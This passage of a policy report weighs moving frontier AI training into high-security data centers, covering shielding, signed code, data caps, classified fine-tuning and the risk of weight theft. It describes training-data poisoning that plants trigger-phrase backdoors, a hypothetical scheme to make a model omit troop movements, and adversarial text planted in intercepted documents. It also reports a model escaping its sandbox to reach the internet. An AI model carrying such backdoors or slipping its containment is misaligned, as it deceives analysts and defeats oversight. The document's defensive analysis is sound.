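Shielding also adds cost. A room the size of Venado's estimated floor, if 15 feet high, would need about 23,000 square feet of shielding to cover its floor, ceiling and walls. All eight buildings in Abilene would need nearly 9 million square feet if each were a single story 30 feet high. An operator could save a good deal by shielding only the machine halls. But Thiergart and colleagues also want a shielded enclosure for each rack that processes a protected model, and the Abilene campus would have more than 5,500 such racks at 72 chips per rack. Each enclosure needs openings for power, cooling and data, and inspectors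 would have to check that none of them leaked. Shielding is well established for rooms, but there is no publicly known example of its use in a data center on this scale.

### Signed code and daily experiments

Inference works well under the rule that only tested and cryptographically signed software may run beside protected weights, because an operator can approve one version of the serving software and leave it unchanged until the next model or repair.

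Training researchers change their programs every day to try a new data mix, adjust the learning rate, or inspect the model to find out why a run has gone wrong. If each change takes a day to approve, a researcher who would have tried five ideas in a day tries one. Much of this work can happen outside the weight enclave, but some faults appear only at full scale. Engineers would have to diagnose those inside the enclave with approved code while thousands of chips sit idle.

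Automated testing and signing could cut the delay to minutes, so this rule would probably slow pretraining but not prevent it. But faster approval weakens the check, because a reviewer who approves hundreds of changes a day is more likely to miss a harmful one.

Reinforcement learning causes a more serious conflict. To learn programming, a model writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, perhaps millions of times. Nobody can test and sign each of those programs in advance. The SL5 draft puts model-written experiments in confined environments outside the enclave, so the model's code has to cross the enclave's boundary, where a physical cap limits outgoing data.

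If 100,000 copies of a model run at once and each writes 100 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, their combined output is 320 megabits per second. A connection that fast could carry out a terabyte of weights in about seven hours. Even if the model's reasoning stayed inside the data center and only a tenth of the output left, a terabyte would take only about three days. A cap of 100 kilobits per second would prevent a quick theft but make training of this kind impossible at scale.

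The operator could instead put sealed test machines inside the enclave, with no route to the weights except through the model's own requests. That would require an exception to the signed-code rule and bring unreviewed programs much closer to the weights. Of the conflicts between SL5 and training, this one looks most like a barrier, at least until someone designs isolation strong enough to justify the exception.

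### Training across several sites

Ordinary pretraining requires all the chips to exchange their proposed changes to the weights after each step, whereas an inference service can run independently at each site.

If the example run takes 500,000 steps over three weeks, each step takes about four seconds. At 16 bits per weight, a full set of changes takes up two terabytes, so sending one between two sites at every step requires more than four terabits per second. A cap on outgoing data high enough to allow this traffic would be too high to be useful, because a thief using the connection could copy a terabyte of weights in about two seconds.

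The SL5 draft limits each enclave to one facility, so encrypted drives are the only way to make such transfers. If each training step required one delivery and drives were delivered once a day, 500,000 steps would take nearly 1,400 years.

Researchers have found ways for machines to exchange data less often during training. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, let groups of machines work separately for 500 steps before combining their results, with little or no loss of quality. The models in that study had at most 400 million weights, so the study is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger. Even if the method worked as well at that size, the example run would need 1,000 deliveries, or almost three years of daily trips.

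Reinforcement learning tolerates delay better, because a site can produce useful attempts with slightly outdated weights. The SL5 draft gives a speculative example in which sites train this way and synchronize once a day by carrying drives between them. Nobody has shown that this would keep pace with a developer whose machines exchange updates continuously.

The rule is therefore a barrier to pretraining across distant sites, but it still allows pretraining at a single site. A campus like Abilene could finish the example run in three weeks. The size of the largest possible run depends on whether eight buildings behind one fence count as one facility. If they do, the links between them can run at full speed through protected conduits. If each building is a separate enclave, the cap applies between neighboring buildings, and the largest possible run shrinks to 50,000 chips. Companies that already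 join distant data centers for training, as Microsoft does with Wisconsin and Atlanta, would have to stop doing so or build bigger campuses.

### Screening a copy of the web

Air-gapped pretraining can use a stored copy of the web, and the SL5 cap does not restrict incoming data. At four bytes per token, 50 trillion tokens of text take up 200 terabytes, which staff can carry in on drives.

Screening that text for hostile content is harder. A detector with 10 billion weights could read all of it using about one three-hundredth of the computing that pretraining takes, but people would have to review what it flagged. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, there are 50 billion documents. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would send reviewers 5 million of them, and at five minutes each the review would occupy about 210 full-time employees for a year. The same error rate on 10 million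 classified reports would produce 1,000 false alarms, or two weeks' work for one person.

A small number of poisoned documents can plant a hidden behavior in a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. This behavior was simple and harmless, and the result may not hold for more complicated attacks or larger models. But the number of documents needed did not grow with the model, so an attacker would not need to control much of the web.

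Operators can reduce the work of review by checking only a sample. Anything the detectors miss does more lasting harm in pretraining than in inference. A hostile document that reaches a model during inference affects the answers that draw on it, and the operator can remove the document. If it has influenced pretraining, the operator may have to repeat the run to be confident that its effects are gone.

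### Training without the internet

Isolation now looks workable for training, at least in a limited form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company statement of 18 November 2026, covers safeguards from research through release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company trains its models without live internet access, in isolated environments behind network barriers. It tests those barriers by having teams of its own models try to get out. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do, and work pauses automatically if one of these models reaches the internet. Staff can also halt a job, stopping the model's output within 35 seconds.

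OpenAI, despite heavy commercial pressure, has accepted a restriction on using live web pages in training that many people would have expected to slow it down badly. Live pages are evidently not essential to frontier training. Stored pages and simulated websites can replace them, though OpenAI's progress may be slower or its training tasks less realistic as a result.

The arrangement still falls well short of an air gap. Blocking a model's internet access does not by itself disconnect the engineers' computers or the company's other systems, and a foreign spy could go through those without the model's help. After a model passes tests, EconoTimes reports, employees use it with access to the internet and company systems, so its isolation ends before its public release. OpenAI also did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach. It had paused training and evaluation of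 its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October after one gained limited internet access.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) also advises developers to limit agents' network access during training and evaluation. Its ten practices are voluntary, and Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the most detailed federal guidance on securing AI test environments.

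### Fine-tuning on classified data

Fine-tuning falls between frontier training and model use. An agency can do it with a small team on a machine the size of Venado, without a link to another site, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights and may put secrets into them.

Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy told the department's components to make their data centrally available for AI training and analysis. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth included data from intelligence assets in this instruction and called data hoarding a national security risk.

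The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes an MIT Technology Review report that cites a US defense official. According to the report, the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models. Staff would bring a copy of a model together with classified data in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first measure how well the method worked on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

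The Decoder notes that until then, language models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them. As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the new training had begun.

Other reports describe military versions that are less sensitive. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites contract papers showing that the Pentagon wanted a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the final contract omits it. A developer can make a model refuse less often by training it on invented examples instead of classified data.

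#### Why the weights may be classified

Under Executive Order 13526, anyone who restates classified information or puts it into a new form has to carry over the source's classification, so a summary of a Top Secret report is normally Top Secret. Whether a model fine-tuned on such reports counts as a new form of them depends partly on whether someone can extract the information from it.

Someone who can query a model can often extract text from its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by sending it prompts. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document. Developers later learned to reduce memorization by removing duplicates and training fewer times on the same text, but an agency that fine-tunes a model on its reports wants the model to retain something from them.

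A cautious official would therefore classify the weights at the highest level found in the training data. A model may have learned only the style of intelligence reports and contain no secrets, but the official would have to prove this from a trillion numbers that no one can read. Even if testing with prompts reveals no secrets, the model may still contain some.

Freezing a model after fine-tuning prevents it from learning new secrets from its users, but the secrets it learned earlier remain in its weights. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a notice on classified and other restricted information from the office that oversees the classification system, defines a closed AI system as one whose behavior stays fixed after deployment unless developers or administrators change it. A model that an agency fine-tuned once and then froze would fit that definition and still contain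 those earlier secrets.

#### What follows for the agency and the developer

Classified weights can't go back to the developer's ordinary network. The developer could not use them to improve its commercial product, study them with its full research staff or run them on its cheapest machines. It would also have to find cleared employees to help when the model did not work as intended.

Fine-tuning also makes it harder to control access among the agency's own users. If the training data comes from three compartments, any user might extract a fact from any of them, so the safe rule is to admit only people cleared for all three. Retrieval avoids this problem because the documents stay outside the weights, each with its own access check. Retrieval is usually the better choice for facts that an analyst needs to look up. Fine-tuning makes more sense for skills, such as reading an unusual type of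 radar image.

An agency could also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, often called an adapter. It could keep one adapter for each compartment and load the right one for each user, while the original model stayed unclassified. The drawback is that an adapter's small size makes it quicker to steal. An adapter with 1 percent as many weights as the example model takes up 10 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Through a connection capped at 100 kilobits per second, a thief could copy it in about nine days, compared with 2.5 years for the full model. The thief would also need the original weights to use the adapter, but those may be easier to steal from the developer.

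Whichever method an agency chooses, it will have to repeat the work often. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026), Hegseth's strategy memo makes the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes deployment within 30 days as a requirement. The department also wants models from several companies. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called its past reliance on a single model a mistake.

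An adapter made for one model generally doesn't work on another, so each new release from each supplier would need its own fine-tuning. The computing would take about 16 hours on a machine like Venado, which fits easily into 30 days. The agency would also have to test every version for leaks between compartments and for planted behavior, and current methods can't yet reliably rule out either.

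## Whether frontier training belongs in these facilities

Training a frontier model under rules like those in the SL5 draft would be slow and expensive, and nobody yet knows how to do some of the work that way. It could still be worthwhile if securing only copies of the finished model left the country exposed. Whether training belongs in these facilities depends partly on their purpose, because protecting the government's secrets takes much less than keeping the most capable models away from rival states.

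### What the documents cover

| Document | Training | Use | Whose models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, passage on high-security data centers | Not mentioned | Yes | Those that run on sensitive government data | None |
| NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum | Not mentioned for the facilities | Yes | Those of defense and intelligence agencies | Orders a roadmap |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | Yes | Yes | Any operator's | Voluntary |
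| SL5 draft | Yes | Yes, inside the company | AI companies' most capable models | None |
| Houchin's June 2026 amendment | Not excluded | Emphasized | Not specified | None; the House appears to have adopted only a study |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | Possibly, through rules for contractors that develop AI | Yes | Defense contractors' | Binding once the department writes the rules |

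The draft by Guo and Tomlinson includes training, which suggests that NIST expects an eventual standard to cover it, but the draft doesn't widen the White House's recommendation.

The SL5 draft covers training because it is meant to protect more than a model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues also list research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model, and the answers that come out. Developers keep most of their research where they train their models.

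Together, these documents commit the government to planning secure facilities for running models and to writing some security rules for its AI suppliers, but not to training a frontier model in a high-security data center or making a company do so.

### Government plans that come close

By early December 2026, no US agency was publicly known to have decided to host frontier training in such a facility, and there was no finished standard for building one. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a June report from the American Security Project, a think tank, noted that nobody had yet produced the standards the AI Action Plan called for. NIST released a draft a month later, but it isn't a standard.

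The Pentagon plans to let companies train military versions of existing models on classified data, which is fine-tuning. In September, Vincent reported on early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models.

The government will soon own a machine large enough for more than that. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle to Build Largest* describes Solstice, a planned supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 39 times as many accelerators as Venado. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, Solstice could pretrain the trillion-weight example model in about three months. But the department plans to connect the machine to its wide network of scientific instruments and data rather than isolate it.

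Congress has also provided some money for building models. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that the Department of Energy received $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to create "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry. The example run would take about 208 million chip-hours, or $625 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, so the $150 million would pay for about a quarter of one run. It is also far less than the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress allows for full-scale SL5 sites.

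CoreWeave and Leidos plan to sell model training inside classified facilities (The Next Web, 2026). This is a commercial offer, not a government decision, and the first customers are more likely to fine-tune models than to pretrain them.

### The least protected copy

The main argument for training frontier models in these facilities is that guarding only the agency's copy of a model doesn't keep it from rivals. The developer keeps the same weights that it supplies to the agency, and a state that wants them will try to steal whichever copy is easiest to reach.

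Suppose the developer and the agency each have a 20 percent chance per year of losing the weights, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If the agency cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the total falls to about 21 percent, and no further spending by the agency can bring it below 20. If the developer then halves its risk to 10 percent, the total drops to about 11 percent. In practice, guarding only the agency's copy would help even less, because attackers who gave up on the agency could turn to the developer.

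Attackers probably prefer the copy of a model that is easiest to steal, although spying also depends on luck. A state that has already recruited someone at the better-guarded site may start there. On present evidence, the developer's copy is usually the easier target. IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) concluded in its report on data center security that the AI data centers companies are now building are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

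Whether the developer holds the same weights depends on the model. With an open model, the question hardly matters because anyone can download the weights. Another part of the White House's AI Action Plan (copy in AGORA) encourages open models, partly because governments have sensitive data that they can't send to a closed model's developer. An agency running an open model needs to protect only its own data and its changes to the model.

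An agency that has fine-tuned a closed model also holds a version the developer may not have. The main reply to the argument is therefore that the government's site is there to protect the government's data and its fine-tuned models. A rival that steals the general model from the developer gets neither the intelligence reports nor anything the agency's version learned from them.

That reply is correct, and it fits the AI Action Plan's reasoning, which rests on the sensitivity of the data. But it means conceding that the facility won't stop a rival from getting the model's general abilities, such as finding software flaws. It also leaves out one way a theft from the developer can hurt the agency. Someone who has the weights can search for text that misleads the model, trying millions of variations on private machines where nobody logs the attempts. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found such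 text using open models and showed that it often worked on closed ones too. Text found with the stolen weights would probably work even better on a tuned version of the same model. A foreign intelligence service could then put the text in documents it expected the agency to collect.

| What an attacker might want | Who holds it | Does a secure site for use protect it? | What secure training would add |
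|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an open model | Anyone | No | Nothing |
| Weights of a commercial model | Developer, cloud providers, agency | Only the agency's copy | Protection until release |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Developer | No | Protection while the model stays inside |
| Training methods and code | Developer and its staff | No | Some, though staff can remember ideas |
| Version tuned on secrets | Agency | Yes | Nothing, if the agency tunes it there |

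The row on commercial models shows the limit of secure training. A company that sells access to a finished model copies the weights to the ordinary data centers that serve its customers. If it uses ten of them, each with a 2 percent chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18 percent, however secure the training site was. If a model is only as secure as its least protected copy, the company has to secure every site that runs it or accept that secure training only delays the theft.

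The case for training frontier models in these facilities is much stronger when a company keeps the models to itself. Christopher Covino, a researcher at IAPS, warned in the institute's response to the AI Action Plan that foreign adversaries could benefit from stealing unreleased models and AI research. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise says that frontier training sites concentrate an unusual amount of value, with weights, algorithms and training data in one place. Thiergart and colleagues, who had such a company mainly in mind, note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

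### A flaw planted during training

Sabotage during training can compromise a model even if the building where it later runs is perfectly secure. Suppose a foreign intelligence service gets a programmer hired at an AI company. The programmer slips a few hundred documents into the training data that teach the model to leave out certain troop movements whenever a report contains a particular phrase. The company's tests never use that phrase, so the model passes. It also passes the agency's check that the files it received match the company's.

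Months later, the foreign service puts the phrase in messages that it expects US intelligence to intercept. When an analyst asks the model for a summary, it leaves out the troops. The attackers never enter the building, and the air gap doesn't help because the attack needs no outgoing connection.

It is uncertain how easily anyone could plant a hidden behavior in a frontier model. The published experiments with small numbers of poisoned documents produced much simpler behavior, and no state is publicly known to have done it. But an agency could not count on noticing if one did. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in its 2025 advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan that there was no reliable way to detect back doors in open models. Detecting them in closed models is about as difficult.

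The risk of sabotage is a better reason to protect training than the risk of theft. Keeping a model's weights secret means guarding every copy for as long as the model is valuable, but to keep an agency's copy free of tampering, the developer has to protect only the process that produced it, up to delivery. Later tampering with a copy in a commercial data center doesn't affect the agency unless it reaches the agency's next update.

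Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS wants the government to require contractors to use secure data centers when they run AI for military and intelligence agencies. He wrote that "this requirement should extend to training and fine-tuning" because states can also attack defense systems through the training process.

His proposal is limited to military and intelligence systems, but it could still be very broad. Most models on the Pentagon's classified networks are general commercial models or versions of them. If the rule covered their pretraining, the leading developers would have to move their largest runs into secure facilities or stop supplying the government. If it covered only the extra training that produces a military version, an agency could comply with a machine the size of Venado. The narrower rule is practical now, but it would not have stopped the programmer in the example, who tampered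 with the model before the government received it.

Even the broad rule would block only some kinds of sabotage. Guards, isolation and two-person approval would make it hard for an intruder or a single employee to alter the training code or a checkpoint, but they would do little to stop a poisoned web page that the company itself collected and brought into the facility.

Many of the useful protections also don't need a special building. Shielded walls and a cap on outgoing data keep information from getting out, but they don't prevent tampering. In an ordinary data center, a developer can sign each checkpoint, keep the signing keys away from the engineers, and require two people to approve changes to training code. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights, though nobody can yet trace that influence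 reliably. An agency could demand these measures in a contract long before an SL5 training site exists.

The agency can also compare models from different companies. Running all of Maven's traffic through a second model the size of the example model would take roughly another 460 chips. When the two models' summaries differ, an analyst can read the original. This would catch many back doors planted at one company, but it could miss one that both models learned from the same poisoned page.

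### The case against moving training inside

The most obvious objection is delay. The best evidence for it comes from Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who supports much stricter security. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he points out that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, while leading models advance in months. He concludes that the work should start immediately. An opponent could answer that the first secure campus will open too late for the models it was meant to protect, with chips that are already out of date.

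Limited electricity could further delay a secure training campus. The American Security Project reported that an estimated 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and that limited power was the main constraint on construction. A secure campus would have to compete for that power or take over a site someone else had planned to use.

The money could also do more elsewhere. The same think tank estimates that closing the gaps in the cyber and physical defenses of AI data centers would take at least $2 billion in extra spending by 2030. That wouldn't bring any site to SL5, but it might stop criminals and ordinary state operations at many of them. A single SL5 campus could cost ten times as much and protect only the models inside it. The better choice depends on whether a few extremely determined attacks are a greater danger than many weaker ones.

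Qualified staff may be harder to find than funding. Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and some can't get a clearance. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but background checks can take longer for people with close family overseas. In its advice to the White House, IFP called for both stronger data center security and more foreign AI talent. A rule that admitted only cleared Americans would make those two goals conflict.

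This objection is weaker for private sites than for classified ones. A pretraining run on public data needn't involve classified information, so a developer could screen its foreign researchers thoroughly without excluding them as a group. The American Security Project found no general federal requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centers. But a company that wanted protection from top-priority state operations would have to accept the limits of private screening or keep some of its researchers out.

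The loss of ordinary commercial use may be the greatest obstacle. A tight cap on outgoing data allows thousands of people to use a model, but not hundreds of millions. If 500 million people each received 20 answers of 500 words in an eight-hour day, the text alone would need about 8 gigabits per second. A thief with that much capacity could copy a terabyte of weights in about 16 minutes. A company would have to choose between selling its new model widely and keeping it under the cap. Sales help pay for the next training run, so a developer without them would need money from the government or patient investors.

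Concentrating training in a few known places also exposes it to physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centers. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the centers hosted US military and intelligence work. A campus in the American interior would be much harder to reach, but an official national training site would also be a more valuable target. Losing it would stop work on the next model, though models already in use elsewhere would keep running.

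Opponents of new security rules usually make a simpler argument, which Arnold attributes to AI companies and their lobbyists, policymakers who put innovation first, and some conservatives. They say companies already have strong reasons to protect their models, and that the United States should rely on moving faster than China. But a company may lose much less from a theft than the country does. The argument for speed is more convincing, because a rule meant to guard against China could help it by slowing only American developers.

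### Private training sites built to a common standard

Most of these costs would be lower if companies kept their own training sites and brought them up to a strict standard. In its 2025 submission, IFP suggested that the government set up "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about four times the planned capacity of the Abilene campus. Developers there would get faster permits, scarce equipment such as transformers, and help financing new power plants. In return, they would have to invest in defenses against state attackers.

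This would reach companies that contract rules don't cover, because even a developer that sells nothing to the government needs electricity. It would also reduce the disadvantage to a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't, since everyone in the zones would face the same rules. IFP would start with existing standards such as FedRAMP High and the top level of CMMC. It acknowledges that these don't fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers, so it wants the government to help directly with design, staff screening and test attacks.

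The government could have offered faster data center permits in exchange for security commitments, but it has already ordered the faster permits. Jenny Marron of IAPS observed that the three orders issued with the plan only promoted and accelerated AI development and did not address the plan's security measures. Officials could still attach security conditions to land, loans or priority equipment, but developers that already have permits and power have less reason to accept them.

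The more recent *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, *Just Security*, 30 November 2026) also favors government responsibility for private sites. It argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. That principle doesn't settle where training should happen, because the government could follow it by building its own campus or by funding defenses, setting rules or conducting inspections at sites that companies own.

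Private ownership would keep more foreign researchers and commercial computing available, but public access would still conflict with secrecy. A standard that covered only the training site would leave copies of the model in commercial data centers exposed. For models sold to the public, officials might therefore concentrate on preventing sabotage, which has to be stopped before delivery, and accept more risk of theft afterward.

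### Switching to SL5 when it becomes necessary

Another approach is to prepare for SL5 before adopting it, as the SL5 Task Force and Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress recommend. A company would build suitable rooms, order suitable chips and vet key staff early, while training and selling models much as it does now. It would accept the full restrictions only when its models became important enough.

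This avoids years of lost sales, and it is sensible preparation even if nobody ever uses it. But the Task Force allows six months for the switch, which is a long time in AI, and an attacker could get in before or during the change. SL5 can't recover weights that a spy has already copied or remove a back door from a model trained earlier. If that model then helped write code for its successor, the problem might spread. When it switched, a company would need to rebuild its systems from trusted copies as well as close the network.

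Companies would also be the wrong people to decide when to switch. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets each company set the capability thresholds at which a model needs the highest protection. A company in a close race would be tempted to set them high, because crossing one would slow its research and restrict its sales. Government officials would be better placed to make the decision, or at least to require the switch once a model passed an agreed test.

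Developers' security staff helped with the SL5 draft, but as of early December 2026 no leading developer was publicly known to have committed to training at SL5 or in a government facility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly warned about Chinese espionage, but in 2025 he proposed disclosure rules that would have made companies publish their safety tests and plans for reducing risks. Arnold rightly objects that such disclosure can't keep spies out, although it could show the public which companies were neglecting the problem.

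### Moving only the most capable models inside

Arnold would sort models by risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose and test more, and the government would enforce secrecy for the most sensitive parts of those models, such as weights and new algorithms. Only high-risk models would need government-audited data centers and cleared staff, and the government would treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He doesn't think a program like the Manhattan Project is necessarily required.

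This would leave most AI development alone and concentrate scarce guards and cleared engineers where a theft would do the most harm. It also fits the argument about the least protected copy better than the other proposals do, as long as the developer doesn't sell a high-risk model on the open market. If the company sold it from ordinary data centers, the secure training site would again protect it only until release.

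It is hard to decide early enough whether a model should be trained in a secure facility. Arnold would base the thresholds on a model's abilities, such as making decisions independently, planning strategically and resisting attempts to change its goals. Developers can't test for these abilities until they have a model, and by then much of the training has taken place on ordinary machines. Officials could instead use the planned amount of computing, which a developer knows before training begins. That would be easy to enforce but crude, because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing, and some very large models may pose little danger.

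A developer could also start a run outside and move it into a secure facility if tests of a checkpoint raised concerns. Carrying a few terabytes into the building is easy, but continuing the run at the same speed would require a second cluster of similar size. The operator could use that cluster for other secure work in the meantime, but would have to be ready to interrupt that work at short notice.

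A cheaper fallback is to move the finished model into one of Nevo's pilot facilities. An agency could keep using it behind strong defenses without first building a secure training campus. The developer would have to delete every other copy or protect it equally well, and if the model had already been released, withdraw it from sale.
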